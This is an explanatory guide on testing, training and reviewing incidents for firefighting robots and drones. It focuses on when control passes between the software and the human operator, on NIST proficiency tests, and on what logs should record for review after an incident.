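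A system that fails in one of every four handovers still has a 6 percent chance of completing ten without a failure, so ten successful handovers are weak evidence that it is reliable. Small trials can also miss real benefits, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean that two designs are equally good.

NIST wants people to practise its tests. That makes sense for comparing what robots can do at their best, but a handover in a fire usually comes as a surprise. Practice can also favour whichever design people try last, as it may have done when Chiou and colleagues compared runs seven months apart. Testers should vary the order of the designs, change the layout between runs and keep the faults secret.

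Standard tests change conditions such as light or moisture one at a time, which shows what causes a failure. In a real building, darkness, smoke and a weak radio signal occur together, and an operator who can handle each one alone may not manage all three at once. For drones, NIST suggests placing the standard tasks inside training scenarios and measuring how far performance falls. If an operator completes 90 percent of handovers correctly on a clean course but 60 percent in a smoky building with radio traffic, the 60 percent figure is the one to use for planning.

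NIST's robot assessments use an "expert" operator supplied by the developer to record the best possible performance. For a buyer, the results are best read as an upper limit, as are those from the Brisbane missions, which also used expert operators. The developer's expert knows which situations confuse the software and may steer around them without noticing, so a flaw may first appear when an outsider operates the robot.

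### Training and retesting operators

Operators can train on shorter versions of the standard tests. NIST describes circuits of about ten exercises, each lasting five or ten minutes, which a group can complete in one to two hours. Trainers compare each person's rate of successful tasks with that of the developer's expert. If the expert completes 20 tasks in ten minutes and a firefighter completes 9, the firefighter scores 45 percent. In NIST's example categories, a score below 40 percent counts as novice, 40 to 79 percent as proficient, and anything higher as expert.

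Drone pilots already have similar exercises. NFPA 2400, a standard for drones in public safety operations, uses ten of NIST's flying tests to measure proficiency. Neither set of exercises covers taking control from software, so a fire service should add at least two of its own, such as freeing a stuck robot and noticing when the software has kept a decision it should have passed to the operator. Trainers should score these on accuracy as well as speed.

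NIST calls operators' skills "very perishable". A service could retest its operators every month at first to see how quickly their scores fall without practice, then schedule refresher training before scores drop below the required level. It should also retest operators, even experienced ones, when a new software version changes the alerts or controls.

### Logs and review after incidents

The log has to show what the operator could have known as well as what the robot did. For every change of control, it should record:

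- who had control before and after, and who or what started the change
- the measurements that triggered it and the software version
- the alert, and exactly what the operator's screen showed at that moment
- the operator's inputs, including any that the software ignored
- the state of the radio link and the delay in the video

The clocks on all the devices need to be synchronized, because a two-second error could make the operator appear to react before the alert. The robot should store a copy of the log in case the link fails, and the base station should keep another in case the robot doesn't come back. Radio recordings also help, since they may show that the operator was answering the commander when the alert sounded.

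After an incident, someone outside the team should secure the logs and interview the operator before showing them the recording, because seeing it could change what they remember. The reviewer then checks, in order, whether the software recognised the problem, whether the alert reached the operator, whether the operator understood it, and whether there was still time to act. The first step that failed is usually the place to begin, though there may be more than one cause. If the alert came too late, the software needs to change, because blaming the operator would leave the next one with the same problem.

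Reviewers should also look at successful missions. One expert in the focus group pointed out that a good outcome doesn't always mean that meaningful human control was present. A robot may have chosen the right victim by itself while the operator was looking elsewhere, and reviewers would only find this out from the log. Checking a random sample of uneventful missions, perhaps one in ten, would catch some of these cases.

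NIST catalogues every failure during its tests to find recurring problems. A fire service can do the same with incidents and near misses, and share the list with other services that use the same robot. It should also add each recording to the logs for the first stage of testing, so that testers can check whether the next software version handles the same situation correctly.
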